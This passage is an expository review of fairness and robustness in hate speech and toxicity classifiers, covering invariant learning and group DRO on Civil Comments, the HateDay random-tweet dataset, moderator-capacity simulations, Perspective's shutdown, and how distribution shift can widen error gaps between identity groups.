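In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) used Civil Comments to build two training environments, each with half its comments toxic and half mentioning a particular group. Of the comments that mentioned the group, 80% were toxic in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% were toxic in the test environment.

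Given a group mention, the odds of toxicity are therefore 4 to 1 in one training environment and 9 to 1 in the other. A classifier that relied only on the mention could not give the right probability in both. Ordinary training on the combined data would produce an estimate between the two, which would be badly wrong in the test environment, where the odds are 1 to 9.

Finding features that meet the condition exactly is too hard to compute, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss. Writing R_e for the average loss in environment e and Φ for the model, the objective is:

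minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether scaling all the model's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the model is not optimal for that environment, and the penalty grows. The setting λ controls the weight of the penalty relative to ordinary accuracy.

The table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained each way.

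| Group mentioned | Ordinary, training environments | IRM, training environments | Ordinary, test environment | IRM, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM helped for three of the four groups. For comparison, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier free of the shortcut could reach 80%. IRM also made errors more equal. The average difference in false positive and false negative rates between comments that mention Black people and comments that don't fell from 50 percentage points to 30.

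The researchers found that IRM relied partly on comment length. Length does not make a comment toxic, but it predicted toxicity about equally well in both training environments, and IRM can only remove shortcuts whose strength varies between its training environments.

Adragna and colleagues also created their environments artificially, and they reversed the link between group mentions and the toxic label far more sharply than would happen on most sites. On the standard CivilComments test, Koh and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 66.3% with IRM and 66.2% by sampling the same four groups equally, so IRM's penalty added almost nothing.

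### Annotations, overlapping groups and wrong labels

Group DRO requires a group label for each training comment. For Civil Comments, getting these labels meant paying several people to read each of 450,000 comments and list the identities it mentions. Methods such as LEIA and POTER need group labels only for the validation data, which is about a sixth the size of the training data, but someone still has to decide which identities to list.

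A classifier can do badly on a group that is not on the list without affecting the score. Koh and colleagues combined Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist identities into "other religions" because there were too few comments about each. Suppose 100 of the 520 toxic comments in this category were about one religion, and a classifier caught only 30% of them but 80% of the rest. It would catch 70% of the category's toxic comments overall, about the same as the best methods' worst-group accuracy.

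Groups can also overlap, since a comment can mention someone who is both Black and gay, but standard group DRO assigns each comment to one group. When Koh and colleagues used four groups based on mentions of Black people, accuracy improved slightly for those comments but fell for some others, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people. Using all 512 combinations of the eight identities and the label as groups worked about as well as the simpler versions, probably in part because many combinations are rare.

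Wrong labels are a particular problem for group DRO because they raise a group's loss, and the method gives more weight to groups with higher loss. If annotators often mark harmless comments about a group as toxic, for example because they read a dialect as toxic, training will push the classifier to reproduce their mistakes.

When Jo and colleagues randomly reversed 30% of the training labels on the bird photos, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, while POTER's fell only from 90.9% to 85.3%. But POTER used correctly labelled validation photos as a reference. With toxic comments, the same annotators usually label both the training and validation data, so any bias they share would affect the validation labels too. The researchers did not test added label errors on comments.

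### What better rankings can hide

These methods also make the classifier less accurate overall. Koh and colleagues found that group DRO raised the overall error rate from 78 to 101 per thousand comments, while lowering it from 440 to 300 per thousand in the worst-performing group. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common each group is on a site and how much harm each kind of error does.

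Narrowing the gap between groups does not necessarily help the group that was worse off. Reichert and colleagues retrained a simple classifier on data with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, both with and without identity mentions. The false positive rate rose from 3% to 10% for comments that mention an identity and from 1% to 6% for the rest. The ratio between the two rates fell from three to less than two, but the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention an identity over three times as often.

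Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, compared ordinary training with two fairness methods: group DRO and reweighting, which gives comments from rare groups more weight. Both raised the BPSN AUC for all eight identities tested. For comments mentioning White people, reweighting raised it from 0.780 to 0.884, so fewer of these comments outranked toxic background comments when they were harmless. But the BNSP AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.830, so more toxic comments about White people ranked below harmless background comments. The subgroup AUCs barely changed. The methods mostly lowered the ranking of all comments about a group, which makes harmless comments less likely to be flagged but abuse of the group easier to miss.

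The fairness methods also produced some very confident errors. Surana looked at harmless comments mentioning White, Muslim, and gay or lesbian people. None scored above 0.99 under ordinary training, but 1.5% to 4.3% did under the two fairness methods, depending on the method and identity. One such comment, "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", scored 0.68 under ordinary training and 0.99 under reweighting. A site that automatically deletes anything above 0.99 would keep this comment under ordinary training but remove it under reweighting.

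The published percentages work out to only about 16 such comments for reweighting and 11 for group DRO, out of roughly 480. A score of 0.99 also means something different for each classifier, so a fairer comparison would set each one's threshold to catch the same share of toxic comments.

Surana also measured calibration error, the average difference between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. With ordinary training, the error was 0.010 on comments that mention no identity. The table shows how much higher it was on comments that mention each identity.

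| Identity mentioned | Test comments | Extra error, ordinary training | Extra error, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 83 | 0.134 | 0.160 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.087 | 0.153 |
| Black | 146 | 0.085 | 0.230 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.061 | 0.092 |
| White | 276 | 0.077 | 0.232 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| Male | 506 | 0.033 | 0.085 |
| Female | 566 | 0.029 | 0.069 |

Surana concludes that classifiers trained the ordinary way are significantly miscalibrated for every identity. But the extra error shrinks almost steadily as the number of comments grows, which suggests that much of it is a statistical artefact. The measure sorts comments into 15 bands by score and adds up the size of the difference in each band, ignoring its direction. When a band contains only a few comments, chance can produce a sizeable difference, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would appear miscalibrated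 when measured on 83 comments.

Both columns use the same comments, so sample size cannot explain the increase from ordinary training to reweighting. For comments about Black and White people, the extra error roughly tripled. Group DRO removed most of the difference between identities, but only because its error on comments with no mention rose to 0.118. Surana's setup of group DRO may partly explain that rise, since comments that mention no identity still had 83% of the group weight.

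Poor calibration makes it harder to share work with human moderators. A common arrangement is to let the classifier handle the comments it is confident about and send the rest to a person. With ordinary training, passing on the least certain 30% of comments reduced the error rate on the remainder from 5.35% to 0.75%. But for comments mentioning White people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more with all three training methods, no matter how many comments the classifier passed on. Moderators would never see many of these errors, because the classifier was confident about them.

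## Research datasets compared with a full day of Twitter

Almost all the tests so far used texts that researchers had written themselves, gathered by keyword or selected to increase the share of likely abuse. To learn how a classifier will perform on a platform, a developer needs a random sample of its posts that is large enough to contain some abuse. HateDay provides such a sample for Twitter.

### One day's tweets

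Tonneau and colleagues drew the HateDay dataset from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, about five weeks before Elon Musk took over the company. It contains 240,000 random tweets, with 20,000 in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. For hateful tweets, they also recorded which group was the target.

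In November 2025, Tonneau and colleagues released an expanded version with 540,000 tweets from the same day. Each language and country now has 30,000 random tweets and another 15,000 sampled in proportion to their early likes, replies and shares, so the second set represents the tweets people react to rather than everything they post.

The country samples are less representative than the language samples because the researchers relied on the location in users' profiles, which identified a country for only about a quarter of users.

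### How common hate is

The first version of HateDay put the average prevalence of hate speech at 0.7%. The expanded version puts it at 0.29%, although both cover the same day on Twitter.

Much of the difference probably comes from the definition of hate. The expanded dataset has one label that counts attacks on political groups as hate and another that follows Twitter's policy, which does not. The 0.29% figure uses the second label. The labels are also cleaner, because a researcher rechecked every tweet that any annotator had called hateful. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

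The two changes did not affect all samples equally. In India prevalence fell from 1.7% to 0.56%, while in Kenya it stayed at 0.2%. Hate was therefore about eight times as common in the Indian sample under the first set of labels, but only three times as common under the second. (The first Indian figure is itself uncertain, since the paper also reports 430 hateful tweets for India, which would be 2.2% of 20,000.)

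Hateful tweets were a small share of the total, but at the rates in the expanded dataset, people posted about 225,000 of them that day in the eight languages. Someone who read 200 random tweets a day would see a hateful one about every two days on average, and more than one a day in French.

These rates are for a single day, and some are based on small counts. The Portuguese sample contained 32 hateful tweets out of 30,000, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.07% to 0.15%.

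### Three tests of the same classifiers

Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective and widely used open classifiers on functional tests, research datasets and the first version of HateDay. For English, the research data came from the *English Hate Speech Superset* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which merges about 20 collections into 338,072 texts. The collections include HateXplain, MLMA and the tweet dataset from Davidson and colleagues. The researchers reduced the collections' different labelling schemes to "hateful" or "not hateful".

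The table shows average precision. Multilingual HateCheck does not cover Indonesian or Turkish, so the functional tests are available only for the other six languages. The last column compares all three kinds of data on those six.

| Test data | All available samples | Same six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | 87.2% | about 87% |
| Research datasets | 40% | about 34% |
| Random tweets | 9.4% | about 10% |

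Tonneau and colleagues conclude that research datasets greatly overestimate how well classifiers detect hate in the real world. This is right for a site deciding whether to delete tweets automatically, because its classifier has to find hate at its actual, low prevalence. But average precision is lower when hate is rarer, even if a classifier ranks texts equally well, so the table does not show that the classifiers were worse at distinguishing hateful tweets from other tweets in a random sample.

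One can estimate how much the rarity of hateful texts affects average precision by calculating what it would be for the ranking seen on Twitter at a higher prevalence. If the scores of hateful and non-hateful texts follow bell curves with the same spread, an average precision of 9.4% at a prevalence of 0.7% implies that the centres of the curves are about 1.5 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86. The next table keeps the curves fixed and changes only the prevalence.

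| Share of texts that are hateful | Expected average precision |
|---|---|
| 0.7% (HateDay) | 9.4% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 69% (HateCheck) | 93% |

The classifiers actually scored 87% on functional tests, lower than the 93% in the table. They scored 40% on research datasets. The calculation gives 40% when only 6% or 7% of the texts are hateful, but most research datasets contain far more abuse than that.

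On these assumptions, the rarity of hate explains the whole drop, and the classifiers ranked random tweets better than they ranked the other texts. This is plausible because most tweets are about everyday topics and look nothing like hate, whereas keyword searches bring in many borderline texts, and the harmless cases in HateCheck are designed to resemble hate.

The estimate depends on the shape of the curves. In the example by Baygin and colleagues, lowering the prevalence reduced average precision much less than equal bell curves would predict. If real classifiers behave more like that, the rarity of hateful texts explains only about two-thirds of the drop from 87% to 9%. Researchers could settle the question by discarding hateful texts from the research datasets until 0.7% of the texts were hateful, then retesting the classifiers.

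The rarity of hateful tweets cannot explain the large differences between languages. The table shows the best classifier's average precision on random tweets in the expanded dataset, under Twitter's definition of hate.

| Sample | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Prevalence | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 31% |
| India | 167 | 0.56% | 28% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 2% |
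| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 28% |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 8% |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 12% |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 11% |
| Nigeria | 51 | 0.17% | 5% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 21% |

Hateful tweets are almost as common in Turkish as in French, but the best classifier scored 31% in French and 2% in Turkish. The Turkish sample contains 151 hateful tweets, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Portuguese has the lowest share of hateful tweets in the table and one of the better scores, although 32 hateful tweets are too few to measure the score well.

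Languages with more research datasets do not always have higher scores. English has the most datasets, but its score is lower than those of Spanish and Portuguese.

### What the classifiers ranked too high

Offensive tweets, the most common kind of error in HateDay, made up an average of 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets in each language of the expanded dataset.

Not all of these are ranking errors. The top 0.5% of 30,000 tweets is 150 tweets, but six of the eight languages had fewer than 100 hateful ones. In those languages, even a perfect classifier would have filled the remaining places with tweets that weren't hateful, probably insults. A better measure would be the share of offensive tweets that outrank a typical hateful one.

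Other errors came from tweets that mention hate without expressing it. Someone might report an anti-immigrant insult by writing, "A man on the bus told my mother to go back to her own country." A classifier that responds to the hostile phrase will give the report and the original insult similar scores. HateCheck tests for this mistake with invented sentences, and HateDay confirms that it also occurs in real tweets.

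In other cases the right label depended on context or on unusual spelling. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) criticises Perspective for scoring each text without considering the conversation, the speaker or the person addressed. This matters on Twitter because 57% of the random tweets in the eight languages were replies. "They should all be sent home" might be about immigrants or about a losing football team, depending on the tweet it answers.

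The annotators also saw only the text of each tweet. They may have labelled some hateful replies as neutral because they couldn't see whom the writer was attacking, so HateDay can't measure how much abuse can be recognised only from the conversation.

### Targets that research neglects

The groups that people attack on Twitter differ from the groups that research datasets cover. Tonneau and colleagues found the largest gap for political groups, such as a party's supporters, which research datasets rarely include as targets of hate. The transfer experiments between target groups suggest that a classifier trained on attacks on religions and ethnicities may not recognise attacks on political groups.

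But for political groups, the problem is partly how the training data defines hate. If annotators labelled insults against party supporters as offensive rather than hateful, a classifier that gives them a low hate score has learned its labels correctly. Training it on more political insults would not help unless they were labelled differently.

In the expanded dataset, removing political hate and correcting the labels cut prevalence by more than half. With equal bell curves and no change in the ranking, that drop would have reduced average precision from 9.4% to below 5%. Instead, it averaged 14% across the twelve samples. The comparison is loose, because the 14% includes only the best classifier for each sample, but it suggests that political hate and labelling mistakes accounted for some of the low scores in the first version.

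Tonneau and colleagues also compared the mix of targets in research data with the mix in HateDay for each language and country. Classifiers performed better where the two mixes were more similar, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of research data was not positively correlated with performance. If this similarity explains the better performance, collecting data on neglected targets would help more than simply collecting more data.

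With only twelve samples, however, a correlation of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.93. Even that range is too narrow, because it is only valid for independent samples, and the English and US samples share the same classifiers and research data. The scores are also noisy because the samples contained only 31 to 430 hateful tweets. In the sample with 31, moving one hateful tweet from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise average precision by at least three percentage points.

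The finding about data volume is weaker still. With twelve samples, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so more data could help a fair amount without producing a significant result. The volume of data available in a language is also not the volume that any particular classifier was trained on.

Differences in the prevalence of hate could by themselves produce the reported correlation between target match and performance, and the analysis did not control for them. Across the twelve samples in the expanded dataset, the correlation between prevalence and average precision is 0.50. Without Turkish, it is 0.77, about as strong as the reported correlation with target match. If the samples with more hate also had better-matched research data, target match would appear to improve performance even if it had no effect.

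Jigsaw trained Perspective on its own labelled comments, so the targets in other people's research datasets could be only indirectly connected with its performance. It is still reasonable to think that mismatched targets cause errors, but the better evidence comes from experiments like those of Yoder and colleagues, who changed the target group while holding prevalence and data sources fixed.

### Ranking tweets for people to review

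In a 2026 follow-up, the researchers used the expanded dataset to test whether Perspective, the open classifiers and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, were good enough to moderate Twitter. For the classifiers that return scores, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, which they asked for a yes or no answer, was not reliable enough for automatic removal either.

Some of GPT-5.1's apparent errors may come from its prompt, which defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. The annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence.

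Perspective's scores are also easy to misread on a platform where hate is rare. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of hate in a dataset that was half hateful, the formula for prior correction gives a 2.6% chance for the same score if 0.29% of texts were hateful.

The classifiers were much better at ranking. Half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. At the average prevalence, 290 of every 100,000 tweets would be hateful, and the 3,200 with the highest scores would include about 145 of them. Deleting all 3,200 would remove 21 other tweets for every hateful one, so the ranking is useless for automatic deletion. But if moderators read those 3,200, one tweet in 22 would be hateful, which is 16 times the rate they would find by reading tweets at random (one in 345).

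Five months after the tweets were posted, about 80% of the hateful ones were still online, and they were only slightly more likely to have disappeared than other tweets. Users may have deleted some of the missing 20% themselves. By contrast, 56% of the scam tweets were gone, so Twitter could remove some kinds of content at scale.

The researchers then simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets and people read those at the top. The share of tweets that people can read each day is:

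share reviewed = (moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day) / (reviewers per tweet × tweets posted per day)

They assumed that each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours and that three people review each tweet. At that rate, 100 moderators could review about 26,700 tweets a day, or 2.7% of the total in a language with a million tweets a day. Based on the average figures above, the moderators would see a little under half of the hateful tweets.

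The simulation prioritized tweets that were already attracting attention, so that fewer people would see hate. It multiplied each tweet's hate score by log(1 + e), where e is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. This helps because engagement is uneven. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in that time, while 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement.

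In 2023 the company, by then called X, reported how many moderators it had for each of six languages. With that many moderators, the system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of the engagement with hate in those languages. English, French and German users would have had meaningful protection, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users would have had almost none.

Protection is weak in Spanish and Portuguese because there are too few moderators for the number of tweets, not because of the classifier. Average precision was higher in Spanish (28%) than in German (12%), but moderators would have seen about 1% of hateful tweets in Spanish and 25% in German. Users posted almost ten times as many tweets in Spanish as in German, and the company had not hired enough Spanish-speaking moderators to match. In Arabic, poor detection made the effect of the shortage worse. A developer who looked only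 at classifier scores would therefore miss much of the inequality between languages.

Twitter could have protected users better, but at high cost. To prevent 80% of the engagement with hate in all eight languages, it would have needed about 21,700 moderators working each day, at a cost of 7.9% of its 2021 revenue. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets, including those that hardly anyone saw, would have cost 16.6% of revenue. If only one moderator reviewed each tweet, and each moderator reviewed 200 tweets an hour, preventing 80% of engagement would have cost 1.3% of revenue. These figures cover wages only, not training or management.

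The simulation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that moderators correctly identify every hateful tweet they read, although the annotators who labelled the dataset agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It also uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to choose which tweets to review and to measure the engagement prevented. Moderators cannot prevent reactions that have already happened, so the estimates hold only if early engagement reliably predicts later engagement.

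### The end of Perspective

Perspective had the highest average precision in eleven of the twelve samples, but the service will run only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and is not helping users move to another tool. Any site that uses Perspective to rank comments for its moderators will need a replacement, and the open classifiers usually performed worse on HateDay.

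Perspective results were already hard to compare over time because Jigsaw retrained the model and gave users no way to keep the old version. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers rescored the same prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing language models, and about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic while only 232 changed the other way.

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to run it on new text. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still check some earlier results. For example, the HateDay paper gives two figures for Perspective's average precision on English research data, 58.9% and 52.9%, and archived scores may be the only way to find out which is correct.

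## Why the loss can fall more heavily on minority groups

Distribution shift usually costs a classifier some accuracy. A common argument holds that minority groups bear more than their share of that cost:

1. Deployment data differ from development data.
2. The difference is larger for some groups than for others, or the classifier fitted those groups less well to begin with.
3. The further deployment data are from development data, the more errors a classifier makes.
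4. Therefore, the gap between groups' error rates widens after release.

"Minority" can mean a group that is small or disadvantaged in society, or a group that is rare in the development data. The argument depends on rarity in the data, which doesn't always coincide with social disadvantage.

### How an average hides the gap

Suppose a minority writes 5% of the harmless posts on a site. The table shows what happens to 10,000 harmless posts if the false positive rate rises from 6% to 20% for the minority and from 4% to 5% for everyone else.

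| | Harmless posts | Wrongly flagged at release | Wrongly flagged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 500 | 30 (6%) | 100 (20%) |
| Majority | 9,500 | 380 (4%) | 475 (5%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 410 (4.1%) | 575 (5.75%) |

The gap between the groups grows from 2 percentage points to 15, and 42% of the additional wrong flags are on posts by the people who write 5% of all posts. The overall rate rises by less than two percentage points, which a developer might attribute to ordinary variation.

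*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) gives a similar example about predicting salaries. As the gender pay gap narrows, a model's performance changes sharply for the workers whose pay has risen, while its overall performance stays almost the same.

### Closing the difference for some groups first

Developers can reduce the difference between development and deployment data, as OpenAI did by labelling some of its own traffic. A site that prompts a general-purpose language model with its own rules may not need a labelled training set, though it still needs labelled examples to test the prompt.

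Labelling more traffic helps the common groups first. A random sample of 2,000 posts would contain about 100 from a minority group that writes 5% of posts. If 1% of posts were abusive, the sample would include only about one abusive post from that group.

### Poorer fit before release

Ordinary training also favours common groups because it minimises average error. If a minority makes up 5% of the texts, lowering the majority's error rate by one point reduces the average as long as the minority's rate rises by less than 19 points, because 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19. Group DRO removes this bias by giving more weight to the group with the highest loss. The trade-off arises only when a classifier cannot fit both groups. A large model often can, but it still has few examples from which to learn what abuse of the minority usually looks like.

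Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, trained a BERT classifier on a public hate speech dataset and measured its accuracy on texts about 15 target groups. The table shows the results for eight of those groups.

| Target group | Training texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 144 | 41% |
| East Asian people | 144 | 74% |
| Gay men | 217 | 43% |
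| Arab people | 262 | 82% |
| South Asian people | 274 | 86% |
| Immigrants | 545 | 66% |
| Black people | 1,580 | 81% |
| Women | 1,652 | 73% |

The four groups with fewer than 250 training texts had an average accuracy of about 55%, compared with 77% for the other eleven. Among those eleven, more training texts brought no clear benefit, and the rank correlation between the number of texts and accuracy was slightly negative (−0.3). Some of the test sets may also have been small, since Shah and colleagues included any group with at least 25 test texts. With 25 texts, an accuracy of 41% would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

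A separate experiment in the same study gives better evidence that scarcity causes errors. When the researchers added training texts about Black people, accuracy on that group rose. But scarcity was only one cause of the low scores, because a change to the model, with no new data, raised accuracy from 41% to 59% for Black women and from 43% to 57% for gay men, while overall accuracy fell by one point.

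In *Centering the Margins*, Raman, Fleisig and Klein (2023) looked for poor performance without choosing the groups in advance. They ran an outlier-detection algorithm on 20,589 comments from Civil Comments to pick out the 5% that mentioned the most unusual identities or combinations of identities. These comments mentioned 3.7 identities on average, compared with 1.5 for the rest, and included more than half of the comments about Hindus, bisexual people and people with physical disabilities.

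The researchers measured mean squared error, the average squared difference between a classifier's score and the annotators' score. Perspective's error was higher on the unusual comments, but those comments were also more toxic:

| Type of abuse | Increase in average toxicity | Increase in Perspective's error |
|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 86% | 70% |
| Severe toxicity | 64% | 59% |
| Toxicity | 40% | 36% |

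Most comments are harmless and score near zero, so they add little to the squared error. A set with more toxic comments will tend to have a higher error even if the classifier handles each kind of comment equally well. The two columns are close enough that greater toxicity could explain the whole increase. A RoBERTa classifier's error was 2% lower on the unusual comments than on the rest.

Both studies concern how well classifiers fit different groups to begin with. Neither involves a shift, because the researchers did not compare performance before and after a change in the data.

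### Testing groups with the same words

A gap between groups can also come from the test itself, if the texts about one group are harder than the texts about another. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this by using 421 HateCheck templates that are identical for all seven target groups. They compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six on the same templates.

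All four language models tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts) above 95%. But two of them missed hate against women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One also missed hate against immigrants more often, by 2.9 points. The tests showed no clear difference in missed hate for Black people, Muslims, gay people, trans people or disabled people.

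A shortage of training texts is unlikely to explain the result on women, who had more of them than any other target in the data that Shah and colleagues used. The explanations the models generated suggest that they applied a different standard to women. In 22 of the 30 templates where one model missed hate against women, it classified the sentence as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, yet its explanations included protected status when the same sentence was about someone else. Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

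Differences in false positives between groups mostly disappeared when Wang and Song used only the shared templates. The differences on the full test came largely from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. This suggests that the models were reacting to the slurs rather than to any mention of the group. These false positives are still harmful, because people do use reclaimed slurs.

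### Groups that fare better than expected

The groups with the least training data are sometimes the dominant ones. Of the ten collections that Yoder and colleagues built, the three smallest covered hate against White people, men and Christians. Each had between 1,816 and 2,328 training texts, while the collection covering hate against women had 27,960.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on machine-written texts about 34 groups. Its F1 was lowest on texts about straight people (63.5%), low on texts about men (73.8%), and highest on texts about Christians (92.8%). F1 depends on how many of the texts about each group are hateful. Recall is unaffected by that number, but it also varied, from 73% for texts about sexuality to 85% for texts about religion. Social power does not account for this pattern, because the best and worst F1 scores were both for dominant groups.

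Classifiers don't always perform worse in less-resourced settings. In HateDay, average precision was higher for India than for the United States, although differences in prevalence may explain part of the gap.

### Shifts that leave error rates unchanged

Even a large shift need not cause more errors. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a change in the prevalence of each group's positive cases, which here are abusive texts. They assume that abusive and harmless texts about each group g otherwise stay the same:

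P_dep(x | y, g) = P_dev(x | y, g)

Under this condition, each group's true and false positive rates are the same in deployment as in development. If the rates were equal across groups, they stay equal, however much prevalence changes.

Flag rates and precision still depend on prevalence, as the comparison of India and Kenya showed. Suppose 4% of the comments about each of two groups are abusive, and the share for one group then doubles to 8%. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05, the classifier's flag rate for that group rises from 8% to 11%, and an audit of flag rates would show a new disparity.

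Asiaee and Aryan prove that, outside special cases, a useful classifier cannot keep flag rates equal both before and after such a change. But the error rates stay the same after the change only if the texts within each group do too. If people who attack Muslims switch from slurs to coded phrases, for example, the classifier may miss more of their abuse.

New text can also be easier to classify than the development data. For example, random tweets are probably easier than tweets collected by keyword search.

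### Why equal error rates may not last

An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, show how a change in the mix of texts can create a gap. If both groups write the same mix of posts, the difference between their false positive rates is an average over the kinds of post, k:

gap = Σ_k P(k) · gap_k

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a minority's casual posts 10 percentage points more often than the majority's, and its political posts 10 points less often. If half of each group's harmless posts in the development data are casual and the rest political, the differences cancel and the classifier appears fair. If 90% are casual in deployment, the gap is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points, even though the classifier has not changed.

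An and colleagues prove that if a classifier's error rates are equal across groups within every kind of post, they stay equal when the mix of those kinds changes. This does not guarantee equal error rates on kinds of post that are absent from the development data. In their experiments on a synthetic dataset, fairness was harder to achieve when new kinds of example appeared than when the mix of familiar kinds changed.

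Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how large a gap could become. They write Δ for the disparity between groups, such as the difference between their true positive rates, and D_g for how far the data about group g have moved. They assume that D_g has a known limit, B_g, for every group:

D_g(P_dep ‖ P_dev) ≤ B_g

The disparity in deployment then cannot exceed the largest disparity that any data within those limits could produce:

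Δ(P_dep) ≤ sup { Δ(P) : D_g(P ‖ P_dev) ≤ B_g for every g }

Here "sup" means the smallest ceiling that covers every case. If moving group g's data by one unit can raise this ceiling by at most L_g, there is a simpler bound:

Δ(P_dep) ≤ Δ(P_dev) + Σ_g L_g B_g

Equal error rates in development make Δ(P_dev) zero, but the sum can still be positive. For example, suppose the true positive rate is 80% for both groups at release. If the shift could move the majority's rate to between 75% and 85% and the minority's to between 50% and 90%, the resulting gap could be anywhere from zero to 35 points.

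For covariate shift, Chen and colleagues give an explicit bound on the difference between two groups' flag rates. Writing β_g for the share of group g's texts that the classifier flagged in development, and w_g(x) = P_dep(x | g) / P_dev(x | g) for how much more common each text has become:

Δ(P_dep) ≤ Δ(P_dev) + Σ_g √( β_g (1 − β_g) · Var(w_g) )

Suppose the classifier flagged 6% of each group's comments in development. A new topic then grows from 10% to 30% of the minority's comments, but only from 10% to 12% of the majority's. The minority contributes 15.8 points to the bound and the majority 1.6, so the difference in flag rates cannot exceed 17.4 points. But the largest difference that could occur in this example is about 12 points, if all the minority's flagged comments were about the new topic and none of the majority's were. If the classifier flagged comments on every topic at the same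 rate, the two groups' flag rates would not differ.

These bounds show only that a gap can widen. Chen and colleagues tested them on US census data, using classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For changes between 2014 and 2018, the bound on how much the difference between men's and women's rates could grow was higher than the actual change but of the same order of magnitude. Applying the bounds to abuse detection would require estimating how much each group's texts had shifted, and platforms rarely know which group a speaker belongs to.

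### One threshold for everyone

A gap between groups can widen even if the shift is the same for every group. Suppose the scores of harmless posts follow bell curves with the same spread for a minority and a majority, and a single threshold gives false positive rates of 6% for the minority and 4% for the majority. The table shows what happens if all the scores move by half a standard deviation.

| | Minority | Majority | Gap | Ratio |
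|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 points | 1.5 |
| All scores rise | 14.6% | 10.6% | 4.0 points | 1.4 |
| All scores fall | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.8 points | 1.6 |

When the classifier's scores rise, the gap between groups doubles but the ratio shrinks, so an auditor who measures the gap and one who measures the ratio could disagree about whether the classifier has become less fair. When the scores fall, the gap narrows, but the classifier will probably miss more abuse.

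The shift would have to differ between groups to produce the rates of 20% and 5% in the earlier example. The minority's scores would have to rise by about 0.7 standard deviations and the majority's by only 0.1. This might happen if the minority's slang changed faster, or if a news event suddenly made the group a subject of debate. Both are plausible, but most studies of change over time measure whole datasets rather than comparing groups.

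The direction of change also depends on circumstances. *Fairness Drift* (2026), which studies pricing models, concludes that changes in the market, rather than the model, determine who becomes over- or undervalued between updates. It warns that a study of one deployment cannot separate the algorithm's effect from that of the market's state. A study of one website during one news event would face a similar problem.

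### Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew

Companies publish little about how their classifiers perform for different groups. One of the more detailed accounts is *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, which the consultancy BSR published in September 2022. Meta commissioned the report, which covers its platforms during the violence there. BSR reviewed internal data and individual cases, and interviewed staff and affected users.

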